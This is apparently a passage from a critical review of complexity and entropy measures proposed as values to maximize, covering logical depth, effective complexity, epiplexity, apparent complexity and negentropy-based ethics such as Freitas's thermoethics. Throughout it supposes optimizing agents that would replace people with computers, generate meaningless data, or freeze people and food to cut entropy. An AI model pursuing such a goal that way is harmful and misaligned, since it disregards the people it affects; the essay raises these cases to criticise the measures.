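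This answers the murderer example as long as people are the main producers of new depth, but it makes the puzzle-solving machines harder to reject, because the third imperative favors whatever produces the most depth. Zenil expects humans would become irrelevant if something else could produce depth more efficiently. A proponent could reply that people will produce more depth in the long run, in ways nobody can foresee. Zenil thinks this reply could be used against almost any counterexample, and compares it to a religious appeal to a plan humans cannot see.

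The reply about genius has a similar weakness. Vidal and Delahaye admit that their principle, strictly applied, seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They respond that people generally assume that all lives are equal, and that equal rights are the solution most compatible with democracy and social efficiency. But the assumption of equality comes from outside the formula, and efficiency supports equal rights only as long as those rights help to produce depth. Their response may still give people who live together a good reason to treat one another as equals.

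Relying on approximations of depth, as Vidal and Delahaye propose, probably makes the bad outcome more likely for a maximizer. An agent that spends a year computing a chain of hashes knows how many steps it ran, and it has some evidence that no shortcut exists, because cryptographers have looked hard for one. Nobody can estimate the depth of a symphony comparably well. An agent that needs evidence of its score would therefore choose the hashes, even if the symphony were deeper.

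An object's logical depth also depends on when its history begins, which is an open question. Vidal and Delahaye point out that the same question arises for other measures of accumulated work. If the history goes back to the origin of life, a person, a bacterium and a discarded pull-tab all share most of the same depth. If it begins at birth, a person's depth comes from only a few decades of growth and learning, and a large enough computer might match it. People do not clearly score higher in either case.

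Vidal and Delahaye make a more promising claim in passing, that scientific theories are important in proportion to the effort behind them, where "effort" means "a well-formed and well-informed effort". This condition could exclude chains of hashes and tables of pointless answers. But logical depth counts steps and doesn't measure whether the effort was well informed. Applying the condition would require a standard for which efforts count, and that standard would decide much of what is valuable.

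Zenil proposes a hybrid framework in place of depth as the single goal. Depth can still serve as a general guide over long periods, but everyday decisions follow principles whose consequences a person or a machine can work through step by step, such as avoiding unnecessary pain. That principle explains better why one should not torture an animal, a question on which Zenil thinks maximizing depth gives little guidance. It would not by itself stop an agent from painlessly replacing everyone with computers. Zenil also says that an AI should adopt only an ethical framework that humans are willing to adopt, and this condition would probably prevent the replacement.

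## Maximizing effective complexity and related measures

Logical depth gives coin flips a low score by counting running time. Another way to do this is to divide an object's description into its regularities and a random remainder, and count only the bits that describe the regularities. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd call that number effective complexity. The computer scientist Moshe Koppel had earlier defined a similar measure called sophistication. Epiplexity, introduced in January 2026, counts only the regularities that an observer with limited computing time could learn.

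### A noisy picture in two parts

Suppose someone draws a black disc on a white grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, then picks 100,000 pixels at random and reverses their colors. Storing the picture pixel by pixel takes a million bits. A shorter description combines a program that draws the disc with a list of the reversed pixels. Assume the program takes 1,000 bits. There are about 2⁴⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 100,000 pixels from a million, so the list takes about 469,000 bits.

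The disc program is a model, meaning it describes a class of pictures, and the list specifies one picture in that class. Other models describe larger or smaller classes.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out this picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any picture of this size | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| This disc with 100,000 pixels reversed | 1,000 | 469,000 | 470,000 |
| Exactly this picture | 470,000 | 0 | 470,000 |

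Gell-Mann and Lloyd keep only the models whose total is close to the shortest possible, then take the shortest model among them. Of the three models here, that is the disc program, so the picture scores about 1,000 bits. If coin tosses had decided every pixel, no description would be much shorter than a million bits. The model "any picture of this size" would then qualify, and the score would be about 100 bits.

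Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make the definition precise:

ℰ(x) = min{K(E) : K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ, and x is typical of E}

Here the model E is a probability distribution over strings, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and H(E) is its entropy. The allowance Δ is the number of bits by which K(E) + H(E) may exceed the length of the string's shortest description. A string is typical of E if its probability is not much below 2^(−H(E)), which is roughly the probability of an average outcome. Ay and colleagues prove that the effective complexity of n coin flips is almost always only about log₂ n bits, or roughly 22 bits for 4.8 million flips, but that some strings of n bits have an effective complexity of nearly n.

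Koppel's measure replaces the distribution with a program p that takes an input d. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use this simplified form:

soph_c(x) = min{|p| : p prints x from some input d, |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c, and p stops on every input}

For the noisy picture, p draws the disc and flips the pixels listed in d. The program p must always stop, because otherwise it could be a general interpreter that runs whatever program d contains, and every object would have the same tiny score.

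### Why ordinary objects score almost nothing

The picture example suggests that organized things score higher than noise, but the formal definition does not work out that way. Ay and colleagues prove that any string with an effective complexity above a low threshold must have an astronomically large logical depth. The threshold is roughly the number of bits it takes to state the length n of the string's shortest program, plus a constant. For a string of a million bits, this might come to a few hundred bits in all. Above the threshold, the depth exceeds even a tower of powers, n to the n to the n and so on, that is n levels high. (The theorem requires a mild technical condition, which most strings meet.)

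The proof uses a catch-all model. Suppose a program of about the shortest length prints the noisy picture within a trillion steps. The picture then belongs to the class of all pictures that some program of at most 470,000 bits prints within a trillion steps. Defining this class takes a few hundred bits. It has fewer than 2⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰¹ members, so picking one out takes about 470,000 bits. The total is only a few hundred bits more than with the disc model, and the catch-all model qualifies if the allowance Δ permits this total.

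Since the catch-all model is shorter than the disc program, the picture's effective complexity drops from 1,000 bits to a few hundred, and the disc no longer counts as a regularity. A novel, or an engraving of a cathedral that takes 50,000 bits to draw, would score about the same. Probably nothing that nature or people have made exceeds the threshold. By the slow growth law, producing something that did would almost certainly take a number of steps roughly equal to a power tower a million levels high, far more than even a slow simulation of the universe's whole history.

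A proponent could choose an allowance too small to admit the catch-all model, but Antunes and colleagues prove that sophistication is unstable under such choices. For infinitely many strings, a slight increase in the allowance lowers the score by at least three quarters of the string's length, which is 750,000 bits for a million-bit string. An earlier proposal, coarse sophistication, builds the allowance into the formula as a penalty, but small changes in the penalty's weight can have drastic effects.

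Gell-Mann and Lloyd also let the user add conditions that every model must meet. In an example from Ay and colleagues, a scientist considers it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137, and rejects any theory in which this value is a coincidence. Such conditions can make the disc or the cathedral count as complex again. But a further theorem implies that, for an object of ordinary depth, they can raise the score above the threshold by at most about the length of their own description. The score then mostly measures how much the user wrote into the conditions, which raises the question of who decides what counts as a regularity.

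### Depth on the busy beaver scale

The busy beaver function BB(k) is the longest running time of any program of at most k bits that eventually stops. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a common version that counts a machine's internal states instead of a program's bits, the longest run is 21 steps for three states, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. For six, it exceeds a power tower of fifteen tens.

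The inverse of this function rescales a running time t to the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then stops. The table of puzzle answers from the discussion of logical depth has a depth of about 10²¹ steps. A program can count to 10²¹ with a short loop and at most 70 bits for the number, so the rescaled depth is at most 70 bits plus a small constant. A depth of 10³⁰¹⁰ has a similarly small rescaled value, because a program can specify that number as a power of ten.

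Antunes and colleagues prove that the sophistication and rescaled depth of an n-bit string differ by at most a constant times log n, provided that the allowance may also shift by that much. The same holds for effective complexity. These measures therefore rank objects in much the same way as logical depth, so maximizing them is not a different goal. However, everything that anyone could build is crowded near the bottom of their scale.

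The strings near the top encode the answer to the halting problem (which programs eventually stop) for all programs somewhat shorter than the strings themselves. One of them, adapted from a construction by Antunes and colleagues, is the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no shorter program prints within BB(999,000) steps. Its rescaled depth is at least 999,000 bits, and its sophistication is almost as high. An observer with any realistic amount of time could not compress it at all, so it would look random.

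No agent could find this string by following a procedure, because that would require computing the busy beaver function. Coin tosses would not help, since almost every random string has a low score. No one could confirm such a string's score either, because Chaitin's limit on provable Kolmogorov complexity also applies to sophistication, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

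An agent that tried anyway would run more and more programs to see which stop, as in the halting table Zenil described. Its score would rise by about one bit each time it had run all the programs up to the next length for long enough that every one that ever halts had done so, and it would soon run out of time. As with logical depth, it would need people only to maintain its computers.

### Epiplexity and its bounded observer

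Antunes and colleagues mention that Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting the model's computing time. A limit would exclude the catch-all, which has to try every program of up to 470,000 bits. But Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication does not work. An interpreter with a time limit always halts, so it satisfies Koppel's condition, and every string again has the same small score.

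Their own measure, epiplexity, applies to a source of data X rather than to a single string. A model is a program P that can produce samples and can also calculate the probability of any given string, both within T steps. Let P* be the model that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. For P*, the first term is the epiplexity S_T(X) and the second is the time-bounded entropy. The interpreter no longer qualifies as a model, because finding the probability of a string would require searching through all the short programs that might print it.

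The observer's time limit determines what counts as random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. But for a time-limited observer without the seed, the sequence has nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

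To estimate epiplexity in practice, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and record the loss, the number of bits a network uses to encode each token (a small unit of data such as a word fragment). Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network's loss falls steadily from 8 bits to 3 over a million tokens. On average, the loss is 2.5 bits above its final level, so the estimate is 2.5 million bits. If the same drop happens over the first thousand tokens, the estimate is 2,500 bits, and if the loss never falls, it is zero. They also use a more rigorous method, training a second network on samples from the first. This usually gives figures several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

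### Three paradoxes about information

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity to resolve three apparent conflicts between standard information theory and experience. One is that a deterministic process can hardly increase Kolmogorov complexity, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of knowledge. The same limit on deterministic processes is why Yudkowsky's simulated evolution scored so low.

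The researchers tested this on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Neural networks had to predict how a row of 64 cells would look 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the networks quickly learned everything there was to learn, and under rule 30 they learned nothing. Under rule 54 their predictions kept improving with more training, so the data had high epiplexity, even though the three rules are about equally short.

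Standard theory also implies that the order of the data does not matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but reconstructing the moves from the position is hard. Putting the position first gave a higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks trained in this order were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

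The third paradox is that a model can have more to learn than the process that produced its data. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and invent the clues afterward, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to reason from the clues. In one experiment, networks had to predict rows produced by rule 30 with up to five of the starting cells hidden. As more cells were hidden, the computation required grew exponentially and the epiplexity also rose.

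More computing can also reduce the amount of structure measured. On a task using the rule 54 cellular automaton, epiplexity rose with the computing budget until it was large enough to simulate the automaton step by step, then fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, because nobody could simulate the physics behind a text or a photograph.

Among the natural data they measured, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail. They suggest that this helps explain why training on text gives networks more widely useful abilities than training on images. But they stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", and that the structure may not be relevant to a given task. As a small example, the extra structure did not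 help with the chess puzzles.

### What a maximizer of epiplexity would produce

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) were the first to optimize epiplexity directly. They used it to choose the mix of training texts for a network with 1.3 billion parameters. The network averaged 43.3% on ten language tests, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection.

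They also trained one copy of the language model GPT-2 to write text for another copy to learn from. The writer was rewarded for how much the learner improved at predicting everything the writer had produced so far, an estimate of the gain in epiplexity. This reward avoided the repetition and noise that two other rewards produced. With a reward for predictable text, nearly half of the four-token sequences were repeats, compared with about 3% in real text. With a reward based only on the current batch of text, the output was close to noise.

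This is an advantage over several measures on which repetition or noise scores highest. However, the optimization was fairly weak and the text was still ungrammatical. After training on it, the learner predicted real web text slightly worse than a learner trained on the output of an unmodified GPT-2. It averaged 76.7 on a set of language tests, compared with 76.0 for the other learner, but this difference was small relative to the variation between runs. The method brought essentially no improvement when Su and colleagues started from random networks instead of networks already trained on human writing. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what an agent would produce if it could search all possible data.

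Such an agent could write an encyclopedia of a billion invented insects, giving each species one of 1,024 colors at random and repeating that color often enough for a network to memorize it. By the loss-curve estimate, each color adds at least 10 bits, so the colors alone add at least 10 billion bits if the network has room for them. An encyclopedia of a billion real insects would probably score lower, because their colors depend on habitat, diet and ancestry, and a network that learned those connections would have less to memorize.

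The invented encyclopedia is neither repetitive nor random to the network that studies it, but there is no reason to want anyone to know its contents. The agent would need no real insects or people who care about them, only a supply of arbitrary facts and, depending on how it calculates its score, perhaps a network to learn them.

### Theories and genomes

The best defense of these measures is that scientific theories and genomes also score well. Both contain many regularities that were hard to find, and a measure that separates regularities from noise seems to capture what is impressive about them. Gell-Mann and Lloyd's definition also resembles scientific practice, where the theory is the model and the observations are the data.

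But on that reading, the effective complexity of the observations is the length of the best theory, and scientists prefer short theories. If the laws of physics take about 500 bits, as Yudkowsky guessed, a universe with 10,000 bits of arbitrary laws would score up to twenty times higher. A maximizer that could choose between them would pick the second, which is harder to explain. Chemistry and biology add more to epiplexity than to effective complexity, because an observer who can't simulate every atom has to learn them separately. But an explanation still doesn't score higher for replacing a thousand unrelated facts, and the unrelated facts may well score higher than the explanation.

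The two-part idea looks more promising for a genome. Bennett objected that Kolmogorov complexity measures a genome's frozen accidents, whereas effective complexity should count only the patterns the organism needs. But because of the catch-all model, a genome's effective complexity is at most a few hundred bits unless someone adds conditions about what the organism needs, which would require knowing beforehand which parts of the genome matter.

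Epiplexity doesn't need such conditions, and a large collection of genomes probably has a lot of it, since related species share patterns that a network can learn. But this sharing also limits the score. Nearly all life on Earth uses the same genetic code, a table that assigns each of 64 three-letter DNA words to one of 20 amino acids or to a stop signal. Specifying an arbitrary table like this takes about 280 bits, and a network trained on a database that pairs genes with their proteins needs to learn the common code only once. If an agent filled the database with a million invented species, each with its own random code, the codes could add about 280 million bits, even if none of the species could live.

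So the reply is right that some valuable things score well, but they do not get the highest scores. That matters less for Finzi and colleagues, who propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data, not as a theory of value. People who use it that way can test the trained network on tasks they care about and choose other data if the network does badly.

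## Maximizing measures that peak between order and randomness

A perfect crystal and a gas are both simple. The crystal repeats one small unit throughout, while the gas is so disordered that there is little to say about it beyond its temperature and pressure. Living things seem to fall between the two, and people may also prefer patterns that do. Many researchers have therefore wanted a measure that is low for both extreme order and extreme disorder and high in between.

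*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (Okamoto, 2019) lists criteria for such a measure, using 1,000 characters typed by a chimpanzee and 1,000 characters of Shakespeare as examples. Very regular objects and the chimpanzee's typing should score low, and Shakespeare should score high. Okamoto notes that researchers have not agreed on any existing measure. Writing a formula that gives low scores to order and randomness is much easier than ensuring that the highest-scoring objects have anything in common with Shakespeare.

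### A peak built into the formula

In 1995, López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, proposed multiplying two quantities:

C = H × D, where D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)²

H is the entropy of a system with N possible states, and pᵢ is the probability of state i. D, the disequilibrium, measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. A crystal is almost always in one state, so H is close to zero. A gas is equally likely to be in any of its states, so D is zero. The product of H and D is therefore zero or close to zero for both.

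The simplest case is a coin, which has two states.

| Chance of heads | H in bits | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 88% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

López-Ruiz and colleagues put the maximum at about 89% heads. A more exact calculation gives 87.75%, where the score is only slightly higher (0.1529 instead of 0.1521).

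But a coin that lands heads 88% of the time is no more organized than a fair one. Its tosses are independent, and a single number describes it completely. It scores highest only because the formula multiplies a quantity that is zero under perfect order by one that is zero under complete randomness.

In *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, Feldman and Crutchfield argue that any number of independent coins should score zero, or at least that six coins should score twice as much as three. If each coin has the bias that maximizes the score of a single coin, the formula gives about 0.58 for three coins, 0.70 for six and 0.08 for twenty. The score for twenty is so low because the probability is spread over so many outcomes that D is almost zero. Feldman and Crutchfield prove that the score also falls toward zero for a large class of long chains in which each element depends on only a few of those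 before it, including many chains that do have structure.

They also report that, when the number of states is very large, the score is highest if one outcome has a probability of 2/3 and all the others are equally likely. If H is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this highest score is 1/3 × 4/9, or about 0.15. A screen that is blank two-thirds of the time and shows random static the rest of the time would achieve it, and so would a screen that shows a page of Shakespeare instead of going blank.

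Feldman and Crutchfield tried to repair the formula by replacing D with a distance that grows in proportion to the system's size. For long sequences, the new score divided by the square of the length approaches h(1 − h), where h is the entropy per symbol. This limit depends only on how random the sequence is, so a coin that lands heads about 89% of the time gets the top score again. *Comment on "Simple Measure of Complexity"* makes the same objection to another measure, that it cannot distinguish different structures with the same amount of disorder.

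*Defining Complexity*, a commentary on an article by Bennett, defends the original formula as one legitimate statistical measure among several, even though the formula does not grow in proportion to size. That seems fair for detecting changes. López-Ruiz and colleagues found that their measure rises sharply as a simple chaotic equation approaches the point where it settles into a regular cycle. The blank screen is a problem for maximizing the formula but not for using it to find such points.

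### Measuring how much a pattern remembers

Feldman and Crutchfield prefer measures with a clear interpretation. One is the physicist Peter Grassberger's effective measure complexity, which they call excess entropy. It is the number of bits of information that one half of an endless sequence gives about the other half. Another is statistical complexity, which Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. It is the amount of memory an ideal forecaster needs, calculated by grouping all the pasts that lead to the same forecast and taking the entropy of the groups.

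Suppose a lamp is never on for two seconds in a row, and after each dark second it has an even chance of coming on. A forecaster needs to remember only whether the lamp was just on, which is the case a third of the time. The statistical complexity is the entropy of this one-third to two-thirds split, about 0.92 bits. The effective measure complexity is only about 0.25 bits, because much of what the forecaster has to remember does not determine what happens next.

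Both measures are zero for fair coin flips, because past flips don't help predict future ones, and zero for a lamp that is always on. A cycle that repeats every P steps scores log₂ P on both, because a forecaster has to track the position in the cycle. A cycle of 1,729 steps therefore scores about 10.8 bits, although it is perfectly predictable. Unlike the product of H and D, these measures depend on connections between the parts of a sequence.

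### The edge of chaos

Another version of the idea that interesting things happen between order and disorder concerns what systems can do. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, studied cellular automata whose cells can have several states. One state is treated as quiet, and the parameter λ is the share of rule-table entries that produce any other state. In one series of examples with 1,024-entry tables, all activity stopped after one step when λ was near zero. Activity took about 60 steps to settle down when λ was 0.40, and almost 1,000 when it was 0.45. Larger values led to chaos.

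A computer has to store, transmit and modify information, and Langton argued that automata near this transition are best suited to all three. He also suggested that life may have begun near a similar transition in matter, and that evolution gave organisms more and more control over staying there.

The physicist Norman Packard tested the idea by evolving rules to decide whether a row of cells contains more 1s than 0s. The evolved rules clustered at λ values of about 0.23 and 0.83, close to Packard's estimates for the transitions between order and chaos. But Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran a similar experiment 30 times in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, and their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, with almost none near the transitions.

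We would expect this because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule that favors 0s will tend to wipe out a narrow majority of 1s, so good rules need a λ close to one half. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that Packard's clusters came from details of the evolutionary procedure, but they do not claim to have disproved every link between such transitions and computation. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, has a λ near the transition, but one example does not establish a general link.

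### Coffee and cream

At a conference in 2011, the physicist Sean Carroll asked why the complexity of physical systems seems to rise and then fall, while their entropy only rises. Coffee and cream start as two plain layers and end uniformly brown, but in between they form swirls. The universe may do the same, going from a smooth hot plasma through galaxies and living things to a thin, even scatter of particles.

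Aaronson proposed measuring this with "complextropy", a time-limited relative of sophistication. Roughly, an object's complextropy is the length of the shortest fast program that produces random examples of a class containing the object. The class must be chosen so that no fast program can use those examples to describe the object more briefly than by picking it out of the class. Aaronson conjectured that complextropy would be high only for the swirling cup. That cup would not necessarily have high logical depth, because a program that contains the outlines of the swirls can fill them in quickly.

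Nobody could compute complextropy for a real cup, so Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette used a simpler measure, "apparent complexity", in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014). They simulated a grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half, and at each step swapped one neighboring pair of unlike particles. They then blurred the picture, rounded each point to mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream, compressed the result and recorded the file size. The size rose and then fell, as they had expected.

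However, it did the same in a control version where any number of cream particles could share a cell. They proved that nothing complex ever forms in the control, because the amount of cream at each height stays close to its average. The rise in the control came from rounding the shades into categories. Where the shade is near the boundary between two categories, tiny fluctuations push points to one side or the other and create a ragged line that takes many bits to describe. When they used seven shades and evened out these borders, the rise nearly vanished in the control but remained in the main version.

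Soon after the paper appeared online, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error in the experimental part. In a blog post also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that an earlier theorem rules out high apparent complexity in the main version too. The remaining rise probably came from the same rounding error. Aaronson still thought the measure was sound but the model was a bad choice, because particles that only jostle one another do not form swirls. Carroll had already commented on Aaronson's 2011 post that an undisturbed cup of coffee probably mixes evenly, and that he had poked the coffee with a spoon to get swirls for the photograph.

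Later studies have found that complexity scores rise and fall in similar models, but this does not show that anything intricate forms in them. Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, simulated a column of coffee and cream, averaged it into 20 layers and rounded each layer to one of 12 shades. The score, which was the number of bands of equal shade, began at 2, rose to 12 and fell to 1. At the peak, the column is a smooth gradient from white to black, and it scores 12 because Ruijgrok chose 12 shades. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) uses a different measure and also reports a rise and fall, for a simulated gas that spreads from one half of a box to fill the whole.

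### What an agent would build

An agent that maximized apparent complexity would make coarse random noise rather than swirls. Suppose the measure divides a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points into squares of 10 by 10 and rounds each square to one of three shades. The agent would choose the shade of each of the 10,000 squares at random, which takes about 15,800 bits to describe. A swirl or a face would score lower because neighboring squares tend to match. Blurring removes only noise finer than the squares, so it would leave the agent's noise unchanged.

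If the agent could only stir the coffee, it would stop partway and freeze the cup. If it could only control temperature, it might choose magnets. A magnet's atoms all point the same way when it is cold and at random when it is hot. At a critical temperature in between, about 770 °C for iron, patches of aligned atoms form at every size. A reader of Aaronson's post suggested a standard model of such a magnet as a test case, and Aaronson thought its apparent complexity at that temperature was almost certainly high. Carroll argued that much of the randomness survives blurring only near this temperature. The agent could therefore fill a warehouse with iron and keep it at the critical temperature until the fuel ran out.

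The measures based on memory can also be high for random data that repeats. A machine with N bits of storage could fill it with coin flips, read them out a hundred times and then start again with new ones. It would score about 0.99N on both statistical complexity and effective measure complexity. No machine with that much storage can score above N on effective measure complexity, because its past can affect its future only through what it has stored. Aaronson and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a related measure, which compares the past and future of each point in a system. Even fully mixed coffee gets a high score if its particles move slowly enough, because its future repeats much of the random detail of its past.

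An agent that wanted to stay at the edge of chaos could run a suitable automaton and restart it whenever the activity settled down. Complextropy would give the randomly shaded squares a low score, since a short program can pick shades at random. But Aaronson expects the measure to be infeasible even to approximate, and nobody seems to know what would score highest.

### Whether life and minds need the middle

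A weaker claim is that life and minds can exist only between order and randomness, even though most things there are neither alive nor conscious. Langton's reasoning about computation gives this some support. An organism needs parts that last, such as its genes, and parts that change, such as the signals in its nerves. A perfect crystal doesn't allow such changes, and a gas at equilibrium keeps no lasting records. Mitchell and colleagues also allow that evolving systems may need some properties of a phase transition to become more complex.

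*The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that higher apparent complexity in the brain goes with richer and more elaborate experience. If so, a low score might be a sign that a person's experience is less rich, but it would not show that iron with the same score has any experience.

Anyone making this claim also has to specify what counts as the middle between order and randomness. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, points out that regularity and randomness are separate properties and that a system can have a lot of both. The answer also depends on the scale at which the system is observed. López-Ruiz and colleagues give the example of a computer chip, which looks like a tangle of components under a microscope but a plain black box with a row of pins to the naked eye.

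Even if someone settles these points, a condition that life needs is a poor thing to maximize. Life as we know it needs liquid water, so a planet without any is probably lifeless, but that is no reason to rank inhabited planets by how much water they have. Such a measure could still serve as a warning, because a region that has become as ordered as a crystal or as random as a gas has probably lost whatever lived there.

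## Maximizing negentropy or entropy production

Other proposals favor one end of the scale between order and disorder rather than the middle. Most favor order and measure it by negentropy, J = S_max − S, where S is a system's entropy and S_max is the maximum entropy the same matter could have with the same total energy.

Two insulated buckets each hold a kilogram of water, one at 80 °C and the other at 20 °C. If heat flows between them until both reach 50 °C, their total entropy rises by about 36 joules per kelvin (J/K), so the pair started with about 36 J/K of negentropy. With that negentropy, an ideal engine running between the buckets could have done about 12,000 joules of work, enough to lift a person 20 meters. Once the heat has flowed, the water contains just as much energy as before, but an engine with access only to the two buckets can't get any work out of it. One joule per kelvin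 equals about 10²³ bits, so it is a very large unit for measuring the order in books or brains.

Erwin Schrödinger popularized the idea of negative entropy in *What Is Life?* (1944), a book for general readers. Adults give off about as much energy as they eat, so food must supply something besides energy. Schrödinger argued that an organism "feeds upon negative entropy", taking in orderly matter and getting rid of disorder as heat and waste. If D is a measure of disorder and k is a constant, negative entropy is k log(1/D), which rises as disorder falls. *What is Thermodynamic 'Negative Entropy'?* compares eating to reheating a cup of tea, which delays the tea's reaching room temperature. After physicists objected to the phrase, Schrödinger added a note saying he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for them. He used negative entropy to explain how organisms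 stay alive and did not propose it as a goal.

### Duties drawn from the second law

Around 1910 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a duty based on thermodynamics, the "energetic imperative": "Don't waste energy, use it." Energy never disappears, so people can waste only free energy. Ostwald thought that all culture aims to limit this loss so that people can use the energy for their own purposes. He ranked his rule above Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that could serve as a general law. He thought Kant's rule followed from his own, because unfair acts provoke resistance and resistance disperses energy.

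The sociologist Max Weber (1909), in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, reviewed the lectures in which Ostwald had worked out the idea. Ostwald measured progress largely by the share of raw energy that serves a practical purpose. A gas lamp with a mantle, for example, puts 10% of its energy to use and a petroleum lamp only 2%. Weber objected that making an artistically perfect table takes an enormous amount of energy, yet the table contains no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size, so by the energetic standard all the craftsmanship is a loss. If Ostwald answered that a beautiful table is one of the purposes energy is for, the imperative would become advice about how to reach goals that people already have, and energy would be something to save rather than the thing to maximize.

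Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, called disorganization the scientist's "arch enemy" in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), the second volume of his autobiography, he wrote that our main obligation is to "establish arbitrary enclaves of order and system". He expected none of these enclaves to last but still thought the effort worthwhile.

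In *The Larger Cybernetics*, a talk from December 1970, the physicist R. B. Lindsay went further and proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" that "we as individuals should endeavor to consume as much entropy as possible". Consuming entropy means lowering it, and so increasing order, in one's own surroundings, as a refrigerator does. Lindsay suggested that this duty might rank with the Golden Rule, but admitted that "we cannot win" the war on entropy.

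Freitas built the most complete system, called thermoethics. Its principal rule is the one about maximizing the universe's negentropy, which Freitas equates with minimizing its total entropy. Three canons follow, in order of priority:

1. Do not destroy.
2. Preserve, if this destroys nothing.
3. Create, if this does no harm and the creation can be preserved.

More specific rules cover dealings between species. Under the Rule of Submission, a species should "willingly submit" to what a more negentropic species does to it if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. Under the Rule of Permissible Suicide, a species may destroy itself if the universe gains more negentropy than the species loses.

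Freitas also holds that more negentropic beings have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. Humans may exploit a forest but must act as its trustees, and the forest has a duty to submit. By the same reasoning, conscious aliens who reached Earth ten million years ago, before human consciousness existed, would have had the right to convert the planet to their own use within similar limits.

### Floridi's entropy is not heat

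The philosopher Luciano Floridi also says people should prevent entropy, but he uses the word to mean the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of informational objects. In his information ethics, every entity, from a person to a river or a database, is an informational object with at least a little worth of its own. His four principles are that people should not cause entropy, should prevent it, should remove it, and should help informational objects and their whole environment flourish.

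The two kinds of entropy can differ enormously. Burning the only manuscript of a poem produces about as much heat as burning the same weight of blank paper, but Floridi would count burning the manuscript as a much greater harm. Deleting a gigabyte file need not produce more than about 10⁻¹³ J/K of physical entropy, even if the file holds someone's life's work. The physical calculations below therefore don't count against Floridi. Floridi also says that stronger claims can override an object's basic worth, and gives no formula for adding worth up, so information ethics as it stands doesn't supply a quantity to maximize.

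### The least entropy for the universe

Freitas wants agents to judge their acts by a cosmic standard, not a local one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls, so no act can lower the entropy of the universe, and the best act by this standard is the one that raises it least. Freitas calls living things anti-entropic, but an organism keeps its own entropy low only by raising the entropy of its surroundings by more.

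The astrophysicist David Layzer argued that the universe's maximum possible entropy grows as it expands, perhaps faster than its actual entropy. If so, total negentropy can increase. This doesn't help living things score better, though, because their acts don't noticeably affect the maximum. Acts still rank according to how much entropy they produce.

A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. At a temperature of about 300 kelvin, that is an entropy output of a third of a joule per kelvin every second, or about 29,000 J/K a day. A 70-kilogram body stores perhaps 800 million joules of chemical energy, mostly in fat, and so has about 2.7 million J/K of negentropy relative to its surroundings. A person therefore puts out as much entropy in about three months as burning the whole body would produce.

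What people know and write adds very little negentropy, though a defender might want to count it because Freitas often equates negentropy with information. A million novels stored as 4.8 trillion bits come to at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ J/K. A human body gives off that much entropy in less than a billionth of a second, so nobody could write fast enough to offset the entropy from their own body heat.

But killing people would prevent less entropy production than these figures suggest. If nobody eats a loaf of bread, bacteria will, and release much the same heat. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* similarly points out that if a tree in the sun were removed, the light would fall on bare soil and still turn into heat. An agent that wanted to minimize entropy production would have to freeze the food as well as the people, and would prevent far more by stopping the light at its source.

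The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin. Dividing power by temperature gives an entropy output of 6.6 × 10²² J/K per second (the exact formula for light gives a third more). That is about 25 trillion times the output of all human bodies together, so stopping the Sun for one second would prevent as much entropy production as stopping all human metabolism for about 800,000 years, even if the uneaten food did not decay.

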